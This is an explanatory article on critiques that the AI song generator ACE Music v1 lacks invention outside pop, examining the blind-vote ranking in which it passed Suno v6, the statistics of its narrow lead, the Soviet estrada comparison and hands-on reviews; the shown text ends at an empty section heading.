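# Reviews of ACE Music v1's creativity outside pop formulas

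## ACE Music v1 and the complaint against it

ACE Music v1 is an AI song generator from the Chinese company ACE. In November 2026 it replaced Suno v6, an American rival, at the top of a ranking in which listeners choose between songs without knowing which model made them. Some reviewers objected that the model wins on clear singing and a rigid song structure, and shows little invention when asked for music other than pop. One Russian review compared its output to estrada, the officially approved popular song and stage entertainment of the Soviet Union.

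A song generator turns a prompt (a written request, sometimes with lyrics) into a recording with voice and accompaniment. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) tried this on ACE's website for its article *全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026). In the simple mode, a user types a description of the song, hums a tune, plays a few notes on a keyboard, or uploads a picture or video clip. The custom mode lets the user write the lyrics, with an AI assistant's help if needed, choose the style, and set the melody and chords. Both modes return two complete songs, usually in less than a minute, and a user who likes neither can generate again. Most song generators go straight from the prompt to audio, but ACE's model first writes an editable score and then produces the audio from it. The company calls this method Symbolic CoT.

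A short prompt leaves most of the musical decisions to the model. "A sad song about a train" sets the subject and mood, but the model's defaults determine the metre, chords, number of verses, instruments and voice. Part of the complaint against ACE Music v1 is about those defaults. The rest is about the model's output when a user asks for something specific and strange, which should override the defaults.

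### The company and its rival

The company behind ACE, 时域科技 (Shiyu Technology), has worked on synthetic singing since 2018, according to DoNews' *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜*, a column of 18 November 2026. Synthetic singing is a narrower task than song generation, because a person supplies the tune and words and software only performs them. The company first sold this as a virtual-singer app, launched in 2019. The app reached about 200,000 daily users at its peak, but 硅星人's *融了4000万美金的AI音乐产品，做出的歌到底啥样？* (2026), a profile of the company, reports that the team found clearer demand among professional musicians. The company then built ACE Studio, a desktop program for them.

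The music-technology magazine Sound On Sound says ACE Studio users pick an AI singer, enter notes by hand or import a MIDI file (a list of notes without audio), add lyrics, and export the finished vocal to mix with the rest of a production. Reviewing version 2.0, Sound On Sound found a much larger catalogue of voices, across many genres, ages and native languages, with controls for qualities such as power and breathiness. If a word or note comes out wrong, the user corrects it and hears the new version at once.

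In that kind of work, a person composes the song and decides its layout. ACE spent years fitting words to notes so that they sound natural and listeners can make them out. Its song generator's good diction is therefore unsurprising, and it isn't evidence for or against inventiveness. DoNews similarly notes that ACE came first on the list for songs with vocals, its specialty, while Suno v6 stayed first on the separate list for instrumental music.

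ACE began developing a model for whole songs only in March 2025, when Suno had been the field's reference point for more than a year. Suno released v6, a family of models, on 9 September 2026. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reported that users can prompt them with text, audio, images or video and can edit a single lyric or chorus by describing the change. The flagship, also called v6, is for paying subscribers; v6-mini is free and faster. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman (2026), in *Introducing v6*, calls the flagship "reliable, precise" and promises polished results in every genre and style. ACE passed this flagship, which Suno built for dependability, rather than v6-wild, which Suno deliberately made less predictable.

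The events themselves fit in a few lines:

- March 2025: ACE starts work on its song-generation model.
- 9 September 2026: Suno releases v6. It goes on to lead the vocals ranking of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, a copy of that ranking from before ACE joined it, v6-mini stands second and the Chinese model Mureka V9.5 third.
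- By 15 November 2026: ACE Music v1 enters the vocals ranking for the first time and takes first place, 16 points above Suno v6. 量子位 publishes its report and hands-on test on that day.
- 18 November 2026: the DoNews column appears. It denies early on that luck explains the result, then grants near the end that so small a lead owes something to chance.
- The same month: critical reviews appear, the Russian one among them.

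Both Chinese outlets put the road from first work to first place at eighteen months. By the calendar it is closer to twenty.

### The terms of the complaint

*Diction* is how clearly a listener can understand the sung words. Good diction is a virtue in a song, but people can love a song without it. The Kingsmen's "Louie Louie" (1963) was a hit even though the singer slurs so badly that the FBI, investigating whether the lyrics were obscene, could not make them out. Clear diction is also harder to achieve in some languages than in others. 量子位 points to Chinese, where a syllable's pitch helps determine which word it is, so a melody can conflict with the meaning.

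*Song structure* is the order of a song's parts. Verses usually repeat a tune with new words, choruses repeat both the tune and the words, and a bridge is a contrasting passage that typically comes once, late in the song. Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody" has no chorus and moves from a ballad to a guitar solo, a mock opera, and then hard rock.

The *pop formula* is the usual layout of a pop song, with regular verses and choruses, a steady metre (the same number of beats in each bar), a lead voice that stands out from the band, and a hook (a short, memorable phrase that the song repeats). Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" has all of these. It keeps four beats to the bar throughout, the voice is prominent, and the hook, which is the title line, opens each chorus.

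A *niche genre* is a style with few listeners or recordings, or with conventions unlike those of pop. Math rock, one of the styles that 量子位 used to compare ACE with Suno, departs from pop's steady metre by changing metre often, so that a bar of seven beats may follow a bar of five. A style can also have unusual conventions without being obscure. Roots reggae, also in 量子位's comparison, is a Jamaican style of the 1970s with heavy bass and a relaxed beat. Its conventions differ from those of chart pop, but it has many recordings, and Bob Marley made it familiar almost everywhere. If a model does badly at math rock and well at roots reggae, the more likely cause is a lack of examples to learn from. If it does badly at both, a pull towards pop is the better guess.

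### Four claims

Put together, the critics are making four claims, and each could be true without the others:

1. The diction of ACE Music v1 is clear.
2. Its song structure is rigid.
3. Clear diction and rigid structure win rankings.
4. Quality or invention drops when the prompt leaves pop.

The claim about diction is the easiest to check. A tester can play the songs to people who have not seen the lyrics, ask them to write down what they hear, and count the correct words. It is also the only claim that admirers and critics of the model have little reason to dispute, since it is praise.

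Rigid structure is harder to establish, because a single song with verses and choruses doesn't prove it. Most people who ask for a song want verses and choruses, so it is reasonable for the model to include them when the prompt doesn't specify a structure. A fair test would use repeated prompts for other layouts, such as a song with no chorus or one that never returns to its opening tune. If verses and choruses still appear, the structure is rigid; otherwise, the critics have found a default that any user can override by adding a sentence to the prompt.

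Most of the argument depends on the claim about rankings, which is a claim about cause and effect. A vote in a blind listening test records which song the listener chose, but not why. ACE Music v1 may well have clear diction and a tidy structure but have won for another reason, such as the tone of its voices. Listeners may not be able to separate these qualities. 量子位's writer, explaining a preference for ACE's singing, cited its naturalness, bright tone, diction and breathing together. Testing the effect of diction would require pairs of songs that differ only in diction.

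A model could plausibly come to suit such contests through its training data. 硅星人 reports that ACE Studio offers two finished songs when a user asks it for inspiration, and that ACE collects the choices, subject to the user's consent and to filters such as how long the person listened. The company had about 500,000 of these preference pairs by October 2026 and uses data from its users to train its music models. Voters in the ranking also choose between two songs. A model trained on such choices should drift towards the kind of song that people pick. But none of this is evidence that people pick songs for clear words and tidy choruses, and those who pay for a professional music program may not share the taste of the ranking's voters.

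Testing the complaint that ACE gets worse outside pop takes two comparisons, and critics can easily make only the first. The first compares ACE's pop songs with its attempts at other styles. The second compares those attempts with what Suno v6 and other generators produce from the same prompts. If every song generator gets worse at math rock, the complaint is a fair criticism of the technology but gives nobody a reason to prefer Suno.

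### Following the prompt, sounding good, being original

"Quality or invention" is also a loose phrase that covers largely unrelated faults. Suppose someone prompts a model for a math rock song with shifting metres and no chorus. The model might return a well-recorded rock anthem with four beats to the bar and a big chorus, which sounds good but doesn't follow the prompt. Another attempt might shift metre as requested but have poor drum sounds and garbled vocals. The fault is a lack of originality only in a third case, where the song gets the metres right and sounds professionally recorded but contains nothing new to a listener who knows the genre.

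*Who Is AI Music For?* (Powell, 2026) describes a real instance of this last case from a different model, Google's Lyria 3 Pro. The model will produce a song that sounds just like ska punk (punk rock with the off-beat rhythm of Jamaican ska). The instruments sound like instruments, the song has a structure, and the lyrics mostly make sense. But Powell could not get the kind of take on the genre that makes a song by Mustard Plug or the Suicide Machines recognisable as theirs. Powell calls this "competent at mediocrity". The result is the generic ska punk that a nameless band plays in the background of a film about college.

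The essay describes a model other than ACE's that followed a prompt for ska punk, which is hardly mainstream pop, and produced a competent song that still disappointed. Reviewers who hear the same blandness in ACE Music v1 are hearing something real, but it may be a trait that most song generators currently share. Users can't always avoid this blandness by naming a band whose style they want. Axios reported that Suno, for example, blocks prompts that directly ask for the likeness of a known artist, so a distinctive take has to come from the model or from a prompt detailed enough to describe one.

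Researchers who score song generators already separate some of these qualities. The results table for *ACE-Step 1.5*, an openly released song generator from ACE, has separate columns for musical quality, including production quality, musicality and memorability, and for how well the song matches the requested style and lyrics. A chart released with *YuE2* (2026), a research model with ACE Studio among its partners, compares systems on song quality and on how closely they match the text. Neither comparison measures originality.

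The closest thing to creativity that researchers can readily measure is *diversity*, meaning how much a model's outputs differ from one another, regardless of their quality. It is an imperfect substitute, because a model could score well by producing ten very different ska punk songs that each copied a different cliché.

When a reviewer reports that ACE Music v1 "cannot do" sacred choral music, the reviewer might mean that the model returned a ballad, that the choir sounded synthetic, or that it sounded like a stock film-trailer choir. A better prompt might fix the wrong genre, but it probably would not make the choir sound less synthetic. Whether it would make the music less clichéd depends on how many of the musical ideas the user is willing to supply. The votes behind the ranking do not separate these faults either, because under Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*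 evaluators hear two tracks made from the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.

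## What the blind votes measured

Artificial Analysis gets from a written prompt to a place in the ranking in five steps:

1. The company chooses a prompt, either from its own set, which covers a range of styles, or from requests of 25 to 200 characters that users have sent in. It tags the prompt with one genre, such as pop, hip-hop, electronic, classical, or jazz and blues.
2. Each model makes one track from the prompt, about three minutes long. For the vocals ranking, the model also writes the lyrics.
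3. The company brings the tracks to a similar loudness, converts them to one file format, and removes any artwork or data that could give away the maker.
4. An evaluator who can't see the models' names listens to two of the tracks and picks one. The evaluator can vote only after hearing at least ten seconds of each.
5. A statistical formula turns all the votes into an arena score for each model.

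### Who votes, and on what

The scores count only votes from what the company calls "validated private evaluators", not votes from the public on its site. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, which covers a similar contest for pictures, adds that the company screens and verifies evaluators before they judge anything. Neither document gives the evaluators' ages, countries or musical training. Jazz players and casual radio listeners could easily disagree about the same two songs, so a finding that "listeners prefer ACE" applies only to these evaluators.

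In the picture contest, evaluators see short hints about what each prompt is testing. The company doesn't mention hints in its description of the music contest, and says only that evaluators select the track they prefer. An evaluator may therefore choose a tuneful rock anthem over real math rock, even though the prompt was for math rock. If ACE Music v1 does revert to pop when users ask for something else, as the critics say, it might not lose votes for this in such a contest, and could even gain some.

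The ten-second rule may weaken part of the critics' explanation of the win. Artificial Analysis says the rule keeps people from voting on a first impression, but ten seconds is about a twentieth of the track. Many songs haven't reached the first chorus by then, and in some the singing hasn't started. The company doesn't publish how long evaluators listen. If many of them vote early, a rigid song structure can hardly explain their votes, because they didn't hear it. Diction could still have mattered to anyone who voted after the singing began.

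The lyrics also make it harder to tell how much diction affected the votes. Each model writes its own words, so an evaluator who prefers ACE's song may prefer its subject or its rhymes. Clear diction might even hurt a model that writes bad lyrics, since listeners would understand every line.

The blind votes don't directly measure one kind of inventiveness, the variety among a model's songs. Each model gets one attempt at each prompt, and an evaluator never has to compare two songs by the same model. A model could give every song the same drum fill and the same soaring last chorus without lowering its score, as long as people liked them.

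Users' prompts are also short. The previous section's example, "A sad song about a train", is one character below the minimum. The maximum is 200 characters, or about 35 words, which is enough to ask for alternating bars of seven and five, no chorus and a half-spoken vocal, but not to plan a whole arrangement. In *Music Arena* (2025), an academic version of such a contest, users write the prompts themselves.

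### From votes to scores

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of one-against-one contests. It gives each competitor a single number and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their numbers. Fitting the model means finding the numbers that make the actual votes most likely. Each song generator gets one overall number, even if it is excellent at pop and terrible at jazz.

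To read a gap between two scores, one needs to know the scale. Artificial Analysis says that it converts the results to "an Elo-like range". Elo is the rating system used in chess, and on its usual scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

Artificial Analysis doesn't state that it uses a 400-point scale, but its error margins allow a check. The copy of its vocals ranking from before ACE joined lists between 3,037 and 3,337 samples for each of 13 models. If a sample is one vote on one of the model's tracks, and the models met each other about equally often, the 95% margin on each score should be about 17 points on a 400-point scale and about 8 on a 200-point scale. The printed margins fit the usual 400-point scale. They are 18 points for every model except MiniMax Music 3.0, which has none because the company fixes its score at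 1000 as the reference point.

DoNews and 量子位 both report a score of 1160 for ACE Music v1, 16 points above Suno v6 at 1144. By the formula, that gap means ACE should win 52.3% of blind choices between the two, compared with 50% if their scores were equal.

Suno v6 had exactly the same score before ACE arrived, so the other models' scores probably didn't move much either. If they stayed where they were, ACE's expected results against a selection of its rivals look like this:

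| Model | Arena score, vocals | Votes ACE should win against it |
|---|---|---|
| ACE Music v1 | 1160 | – |
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 52.3% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 54.0% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 58.3% |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 | 65.6% |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | 71.5% |
| Melodia v3 | 964 | 75.6% |

ACE should lose about one vote in four even against Melodia v3, which was last in the earlier copy, and 46 in 100 against Suno's free model. These differences are modest, although 量子位 reports that one user on X greeted the result with "R.I.P. Suno".

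### How firm the lead is

If evaluators had compared only ACE and Suno v6, and ACE had won 52.3% of the votes, ruling out a tie would take about 1,800 votes. With *n* votes, the 95% margin of error on a share near one half is about 0.98 ÷ √*n*, which at that number equals ACE's lead of 2.3 percentage points over 50%. Even then, a model whose true share was 52.3% would fail the test half the time by chance. The organisers would need about 3,700 votes to give it an 80% chance of passing.

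Voters have probably compared ACE and Suno v6 directly far less often than that. If ACE has collected about 3,000 votes, like the other models, and has been paired equally often with each of its 13 rivals, only about 230 of those votes were on a pair with Suno v6. Those votes alone give a margin of error of more than six percentage points, which is too large to detect a two-point lead.

The Bradley–Terry model addresses this by also using the votes on other pairs. If ACE beats Mureka V9.5 more often than Suno v6 does, that counts in ACE's favour. With all the votes included, the margin on the gap between two models is about 18 points. This is the same as the margin on one score, because each score is itself a gap from MiniMax Music 3.0, which is fixed at 1000. An 18-point margin is about as precise as 1,400 direct votes would give, still short of the 1,800.

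The Chinese reports don't give an error margin for ACE. If it is similar to the other models' margins, ACE's true position is between 2 points behind Suno v6 and 34 points ahead. Two equally popular models would end up at least 16 points apart by chance about one time in twelve. A 16-point gap therefore suggests that ACE is ahead, but the evidence is weaker than researchers usually accept.

The earlier vocals ranking also has a 16-point gap, between Eleven Music v2.5, which was seventh with 1016 points, and MiniMax Music 3.0, which was ninth. Artificial Analysis lists a range of plausible ranks for each model, which it gets by simulating the whole ranking. The range for MiniMax Music 3.0 was seventh to twelfth, so it could have belonged in seventh place. The range for Eleven Music, which was 17 points below seventh place, began at eighth. A gap of 16 points is therefore about the limit of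 what that number of votes can separate.

Arena, another site that ranks AI models, handles the problem by publishing both a raw rank without ties, which always puts one model first, and the range of ranks that the error margins allow. Headlines about ACE used the equivalent of the raw rank. On the assumptions above, ACE's range would probably be first to second.

The remark in DoNews that such a small lead is partly due to chance is therefore fair, and the true uncertainty may be a little larger than the stated margins. In its method for pictures, Artificial Analysis warns that it treats every vote as independent, so its intervals may be slightly too narrow if votes from one evaluator or on one prompt tend to agree. The music ranking uses the same rating method. If one evaluator loves the tone of ACE's singers and votes 50 times, the formula counts those votes as 50 separate pieces of evidence,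 although they mostly reflect one person's taste.

ACE's 58-point lead over Mureka V9.5, however, is too large to be explained by chance, at more than three times the likely margin. Whether or not ACE is ahead of Suno v6, evaluators like its songs about as much as Suno's and more than those of nearly every other generator on the list. This is evidence against the claim that the model is bad at songs in general.

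### Music without vocals

On the instrumental ranking, DoNews puts Suno v6 first with 1148 points. It gives no score for ACE, which could have placed anywhere below first or not been ranked at all. ACE's website can make instrumental music, since 量子位 used it to generate background music for a restaurant. But Artificial Analysis tests a model on instrumentals only if the connection it uses to run the model allows vocals to be turned off.

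An instrumental score for ACE would help assess the complaint, because it would take singing out of the comparison. If ACE scored well below Suno v6 on instrumentals, that would support the view that its voices won the vocals ranking. It wouldn't show whether diction was the reason, since instrumentals also lack vocal tone and breathing.

Suno's 1148 and ACE's 1160 can't be compared because they come from different contests with different votes, and each score has meaning only relative to the others on its own list. Scores from different dates can't be compared either. In Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, an older table from before v6 joined, Suno V5.5 has 1171 points, more than v6 has now. This doesn't mean Suno got worse, because the older table includes a different set of models and uses Lyria 2 as its reference point.

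Suno was also second in the older table, where Mureka V9 led with 1177 points, six more than Suno V5.5. The company gave both models a rank range of first to second. DoNews therefore overstated Suno's record when it said Suno had ruled the charts for three years running, at least for instrumental music.

### Scores by genre

Comparing ACE and Suno v6 in each genre would be the most direct test of the complaint. Every prompt has a genre tag, so Artificial Analysis can apply the same formula to the jazz or classical prompts alone, and it lets visitors filter the ranking by genre once a genre has enough votes. But no genre scores for ACE Music v1 are available. DoNews and 量子位 report only its overall result, and the copy of the vocals ranking from before ACE joined has a single score for each model.

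If genre scores do appear, they will be much less precise than the overall ones. With ACE's roughly 3,000 votes spread evenly over ten genres, for example, each genre would have 300, and the margin of error would grow from 18 points to about 57. A model that was level with its rival in jazz might then appear to win anywhere from 42% to 58% of the votes, so only a large weakness would stand out.

The tags are also broad. The company's listed examples don't include math rock or roots reggae, and a sacred choral piece would presumably be tagged as classical, along with film scores and string quartets. A model could therefore get a respectable classical score even if its choral music were very poor.

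A genre score also doesn't measure how good the music is in absolute terms. It could show that ACE loses its lead over Suno v6 when the prompt is for jazz, but not that ACE's jazz is worse than its pop. If every generator's jazz were worse than its pop by the same amount, the scores would stay the same, because evaluators would still have to choose one track from each pair.

### How a mix of prompts can hide a weakness

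Without genre scores there is only the overall result, which is an average over whatever prompts the company used. An invented example shows how much such an average can conceal. Imagine a model that wins 60% of the votes against its rival when the prompt is for pop and only 40% when it is for anything else. On the 400-point scale, the model is 70 points better than its rival at pop and 70 points worse at the rest. Its overall result depends entirely on how many of the prompts are for pop:

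| Share of pop prompts | Overall share of wins | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | −42 |
| 40% | 48% | −14 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 61.5% | 52.3% | +16 |
| 80% | 56% | +42 |

If about 62% of the prompts are pop, the invented model has the same lead over Suno v6 as ACE. If half are pop, it ties, and if fewer than half are, it loses, even though its music is the same. ACE's result could also come from a model that wins 52.3% of the votes in every genre, or from one that loses narrowly at pop and makes up for it in the other genres. The last would be the opposite of what the critics describe. All three models would rank first, because the ranking is based on which model these evaluators preferred on average for these prompts.

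Knowing the share of pop prompts would narrow the possibilities, but Artificial Analysis doesn't publish it. Its picture contest gives each category of prompt equal weight. If its music contest did the same, with pop as one of at least five genres, pop would make up at most a fifth of the prompts. A model that won 60% of the pop votes would then have to win slightly more than half of the others to reach 52.3% overall. That would make it hard to defend the simplest version of the complaint, that ACE ranks where it does because of pop and fails at everything else.

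Even that would not refute the complaint about niche genres. "Everything else" includes hip-hop, electronic music and rock, which have huge audiences and plenty of recordings to learn from. A model could do well at all of them and still do badly when a user asks for math rock. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 5% of the prompts are for niche genres. A model that won only 30% of the votes on those would still reach 52.3% overall by winning 53.5% of the rest. If it lost every niche vote, it would need 55% of the rest to reach the same total. A model that won every niche vote but only 45% of the others would still come second.

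## The critical reviews

Most of the criticism of ACE Music v1 comes from two reviews from November 2026. One is the Russian review that mentioned estrada. The other, by Jose Antonio Lanz for Decrypt, a cryptocurrency and AI news site, is favourable but includes a reservation about niche genres.

### The comparison with estrada

The full text of the Russian review was unavailable, so its author, its prompts, and the number and language of the songs are unknown. It is also unclear whether Suno v6 got the same prompts. The remaining detail is the comparison with Soviet estrada, which means little without some idea of what estrada was like.

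The word comes from the French *estrade*, a raised platform, and in Russian it covers the short acts performed on one, such as songs, comic monologues, dances and conjuring. The Soviet state ran the whole business. Concert agencies employed the performers, artistic councils heard each programme before the public did, and from 1964 a single state company, Melodiya, made the country's records. A song usually had a professional composer and a professional poet, and the singer was often a third person with classical training. The baritone Muslim Magomayev, one of the biggest stars, had studied at a conservatory and also sang opera.

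In a typical Soviet estrada song, the singer delivers every word clearly in front of a light orchestra, verses and choruses alternate, and the arrangement doesn't obscure the voice. A council has vetted the lyrics, which rarely offend anyone. Applied to a song generator, "Soviet estrada" could therefore mean that the delivery is clear, that the arrangement is orderly, or that the songs take few risks. Only the lack of risk is plainly a fault, since clear delivery and an orderly arrangement are virtues in most songs.

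Estrada was less uniform than that. Its best-known performance outside Russia is probably Eduard Khil's "Trololo", which spread online in 2010. Khil sings only nonsense syllables, so there are no words to enunciate. David Tukhmanov's album *On the Wave of My Memory* (1976), released by Melodiya, set poems by Sappho, Baudelaire and Verlaine to something close to progressive rock. Tukhmanov also wrote "Victory Day" (1975), which Russians now sing every 9 May. The judges of an official song contest were dismayed by it because they heard a foxtrot in it. People who use estrada as shorthand for safe music are thinking of the average product.

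Without the word "Soviet", estrada can also mean today's pop stage. In *Продюсер Рудченко* (2026), a report from the Russian state broadcaster RT, the producer and critic Pavel Rudchenko predicts that AI content on the estrada will dwindle because listeners are tired of it. The review compares ACE's songs to the older Soviet estrada, which probably implies that they sound dated as well as cautious.

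Russian readers needn't have taken this as an insult. *Настоящий хит не стареет. Чем запомнится первый фестиваль советской песни "Голоса наследников"* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, about a festival of Soviet song, cites a media service it doesn't name. According to the service, Russians aged 18 to 24 put Soviet-era songs on repeat more often than any other generation, and plays over six months were up 156% on the same period of 2025. "Soviet-era songs" could also include wartime ballads and rock, and the growth rate doesn't show how many people were listening at the start. Even so, a model that reliably made songs in this style might please a lot of people, including voters in a blind listening test.

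The comparison with estrada is mostly a criticism of how ACE Music v1 handles pop. Estrada was popular song, so a reviewer who asks for a popular song and gets something like estrada has found an old-fashioned default. To support the complaint about niche genres, the reviewer would need to have asked for a genre such as math rock and got estrada back. The result may also depend on the language of the lyrics. If the songs were in Russian, the model may have learned the style from Russian recordings in its training data, and the same prompt in English might not produce it.

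### Decrypt's reservation

Lanz's review appeared on 11 November 2026, four days before 量子位 reported that ACE had placed first. Its summary praises the model's natural vocals and strong structure and adds that niche genres remain a challenge.

This supports less of the critics' case than it seems to. Vocals can sound natural without clear diction, and a newsreader's precise consonants would sound stiff in a love song. Structure can also be strong without being rigid. A song's structure is strong if its parts belong together and each arrives at a good moment, and a model could manage that with a different layout every time. Lanz and the harsher critics may have heard different traits, or they may have heard the same trait and judged it differently, since a chorus that arrives exactly when expected can satisfy one listener and bore another.

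The reservation does match the critics' view, though it is milder. Saying that niche genres *remain* a challenge implies that they are an old problem ACE hasn't solved yet. Lanz could believe that and still think ACE handles niche genres better than Suno v6. In a summary, "niche genres" might also be based on one disappointing song or on twenty.

The two reviews are compatible, but neither confirms the other. The Russian comparison suggests caution and perhaps datedness, while Decrypt's summary suggests skill with a limited range.

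### Whether the fault is peculiar to ACE

Russian commentators were calling AI music formulaic before ACE reached the ranking. In RT's *Профессор Миркес* (2026), Yevgeny Mirkes, a professor at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology near Moscow, says listeners can recognise AI music because it is formulaic. RT published this on 10 September, Moscow time, about six hours after Suno announced v6 and two months before ACE took first place, so Mirkes had presumably based his opinion on older models.

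In RT's *Композитор Ревтов сравнил песни нейросетей с пазлом из разных треков* (2026), published on 22 October, the composer Sergei Revtov compares AI songs to a jigsaw puzzle made of fragments of different pieces, often with no single line and no development. This is nearly the opposite of rigid structure, which lets the listener tell what is coming next. A month earlier, in RT's *Продюсер Ревтов* (2026), he had said that AI music would become harder and harder to tell from music by people.

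Music can have both faults at once, and an eighteenth-century parlour game shows how. The musicologist Виленская, in *Почему нам нравится ИИ-музыка и куда это нас приведёт*, recalls that people in Mozart's day composed pieces by throwing dice and looking up ready-made bars in a table. In the best-known version, which publishers attributed to Mozart, the player throws two dice for each of sixteen bars. Two dice give eleven possible totals, and the table has a bar for each total at each position. The number of possible pieces is

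11^16 ≈ 46,000,000,000,000,000

Each piece is a patchwork, because nobody planned for its fifth bar to follow its fourth. Each is also formulaic, because every piece has the same length and metre, and the composer gave all the candidate bars for a given position much the same harmony so that any of them would fit its neighbours. A song generator could draw both Mirkes's criticism and Revtov's in the same way, by filling a fixed layout with material that doesn't develop, even if it produced an enormous number of different songs.

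Виленская's history also suggests why the complaint about formulas is fairly new. Composers who handed decisions to chance or to machines often wanted to be surprised. Marcel Duchamp had a performer shuffle cards with notes on them, John Cage tossed coins, and Brian Eno ran tape loops around chair legs at different speeds. The *Illiac Suite* of 1956, a string quartet that two scientists generated with a room-sized computer, still sounded inhuman, though it wasn't random in that way. The program chose each note much as an old mobile phone guessed the next letter, and Виленская finds the result normal enough from moment to moment but without any logic of form. Revtov hears something similar in AI songs seventy years later.

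Later programs imitated human composers. In the 1980s the composer David Cope wrote one that recombined the music of Bach, and later MuseNet, a neural network trained on files of notes, imitated the styles of many composers. Unlike the program that produced the *Illiac Suite*, a present-day generator can follow a pop formula, and most of its users want it to. A couple who ask for a wedding song, for example, would take tape loops for a software fault.

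Suno, ACE's main rival, appears to think it can't make this choice for every user. In announcing v6, Shulman says the company released v6-wild alongside the flagship because some people want precision and control while others want "a creative spark that takes them somewhere unexpected". Suno evidently found it easier to sell dependability and surprise separately, but that doesn't prove that one model can't offer both.

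There is a little evidence that Suno's surprising model, v6-wild, makes lower-quality songs than the flagship. M·A·P's *YuE2 · Frontier Music with Symbolic Planning* (2026), YuE2's project page, rates song quality over 192 prompts and gives the flagship 6.56 and v6-wild 6.42. The gap is small, and Suno's older v5 scores higher than both at 6.87, so predictability is clearly not the only thing that affects the score.

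If AI music models across the field have to be cautious to be dependable, a user who finds ACE Music v1 too tame won't necessarily be happier with Suno's flagship and should probably try v6-wild first. The Russian commentators, Mirkes and Revtov, can't settle whether that's true because they were talking about AI music in general. Their comments suggest that the fault is common, but not whether ACE has more of it than its rivals.

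### What a hands-on test can show

Reviewers can listen to a whole song, check it against its prompt, generate ten more from the same prompt, and explain what was wrong, none of which the blind votes involve. A single clear failure, such as a steady four-beat anthem returned for a math rock prompt, is enough to prove that ACE sometimes fails to follow such requests.

It is much harder to find out how often it does so. Suppose half of a model's songs in niche genres are poor. A reviewer who makes three songs has a one in eight chance of getting three poor ones, and may well conclude that the model is hopeless outside pop. For longer runs of failures, the last column of the table gives the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the lowest failure rate that fits the result.

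| Songs made, all of them poor | Chance of this if half of all songs are poor | Lowest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 29% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 48% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 69% |

Three failures could therefore come from a model that gets niche genres right most of the time. Favourable reviews can be also inconclusive, because after three good songs in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 71%.

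Reviewers can only tell a weakness in a genre from bad luck by making several songs in that genre. Trying more genres doesn't help if they make only one song in each. If a model fails 20% of the time in every genre, a reviewer who tries ten genres will get two failures on average, and at least one 89% of the time. That reviewer might truthfully report that the model failed at Gregorian chant and drone metal, while another using the same ten prompts might report that it failed at bossa nova and polka.

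The failure rate also depends on which songs the reviewer counts. ACE's website returns two songs for each prompt. If half of all songs are poor, and the two are independent, a reviewer who judges the better song of each pair will find a failure rate of 25%, because both songs must be poor for the prompt to fail. A reviewer who marks down every prompt that produced a poor song will find 75%. M·A·P reports a more generous "best-of-8" result for YuE2 alongside its ordinary one. On the same assumptions, all eight songs would be poor for only one prompt in 256. Songs from the same prompt probably share some faults, which would bring these figures closer together, but the choice of which songs to count still makes a large difference.

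Comparing ACE with Suno takes even more songs. A reviewer might give both models the same three prompts and find that ACE fails every time while Suno v6 never does. That result could still be chance, because if three of the six songs are poor and the models are equally good, all three poor songs will come from the same model one time in ten. Most real differences would be smaller. If ACE failed at 50% of niche prompts and Suno at 30%, a tester would need about 90 songs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester should also not know which model made each song, since having read that ACE is good at pop and bad at everything else may bias their judgment.

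Finally, the result depends on who writes the prompts. In RT's *Продюсер Краев* (2026), the producer Igor Kraev says that making a good track with AI is hard and that professional artists use the tools differently from ordinary users. A guitarist who specifies the metres, the tuning and the order of the sections may get good math rock from ACE Music v1 where a reviewer who types "math rock, female singer" does not. A review therefore needs to include its prompts. One good song from the guitarist would show that ACE can make math rock, though most people who ask for it might still be disappointed.

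## Reviewers who heard it differently

量子位 tried ACE Music v1 on some kinds of music that critics say it can't make, and liked the results. The writer, who signs as 一水 (Yishui), compared it with Suno v6 on math rock, K-pop and roots reggae, then ran four rounds of prompts on ACE alone. Yishui wanted to know what someone with no knowledge of music theory or arranging could get out of the model.

### Three songs each from ACE and Suno

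For each style, Yishui posted two songs made from the same prompt without saying which model made which, so readers could choose before seeing the answers. Yishui mostly judged the voices and found ACE's more natural, especially in K-pop, where the female voice was bright and the diction and breathing were smooth. To Yishui, Suno's voices seemed to float, as if under a layer of electronic sound. Yishui named no winner for math rock or roots reggae, and added that music is subjective and any choice was fine.

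Yishui also admitted to agonising over the choice a few times in only three pairs. The arena scores suggest this is normal. If ACE wins 52.3% of blind choices against Suno v6, a listener will prefer ACE in all three pairs about one time in seven, and Suno in all three about one time in nine.

The two math rock songs bore most directly on the complaint. Yishui explains that math rock changes metre without warning, but reports only that the music was exciting, not whether the metre changed in either song. A song with busy guitars and four steady beats to the bar could have been just as exciting. Readers can check by counting to four repeatedly as the song plays. If "one" lands on the strong beat throughout, the model has made ordinary rock.

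The other two pairs are less informative. K-pop is pop, so the critics would expect ACE to do well at it. For roots reggae, Yishui describes the genre but doesn't say how closely either song followed it, such as whether the drums left the first beat of the bar empty, as they often do in this style.

Yishui compared ACE with Suno's flagship, so even a clear win for ACE in math rock would not have shown whether the less predictable v6-wild was better at the genre.

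Older comparisons with Suno may not help either. InternetUA's *У відповідь на позови. Suno представила шосте покоління ШІ-моделей для генерування музики* (2026), a Ukrainian news item on the launch of v6, reports that Suno trained the new models on licensed data from Warner, BMG and Believe, and that the company insists it didn't use the data behind earlier versions. This change could have made Suno better or worse at a niche genre. The company also plans to retire its old models, after which nobody will be able to run them on the same prompts.

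### Four rounds with ACE alone

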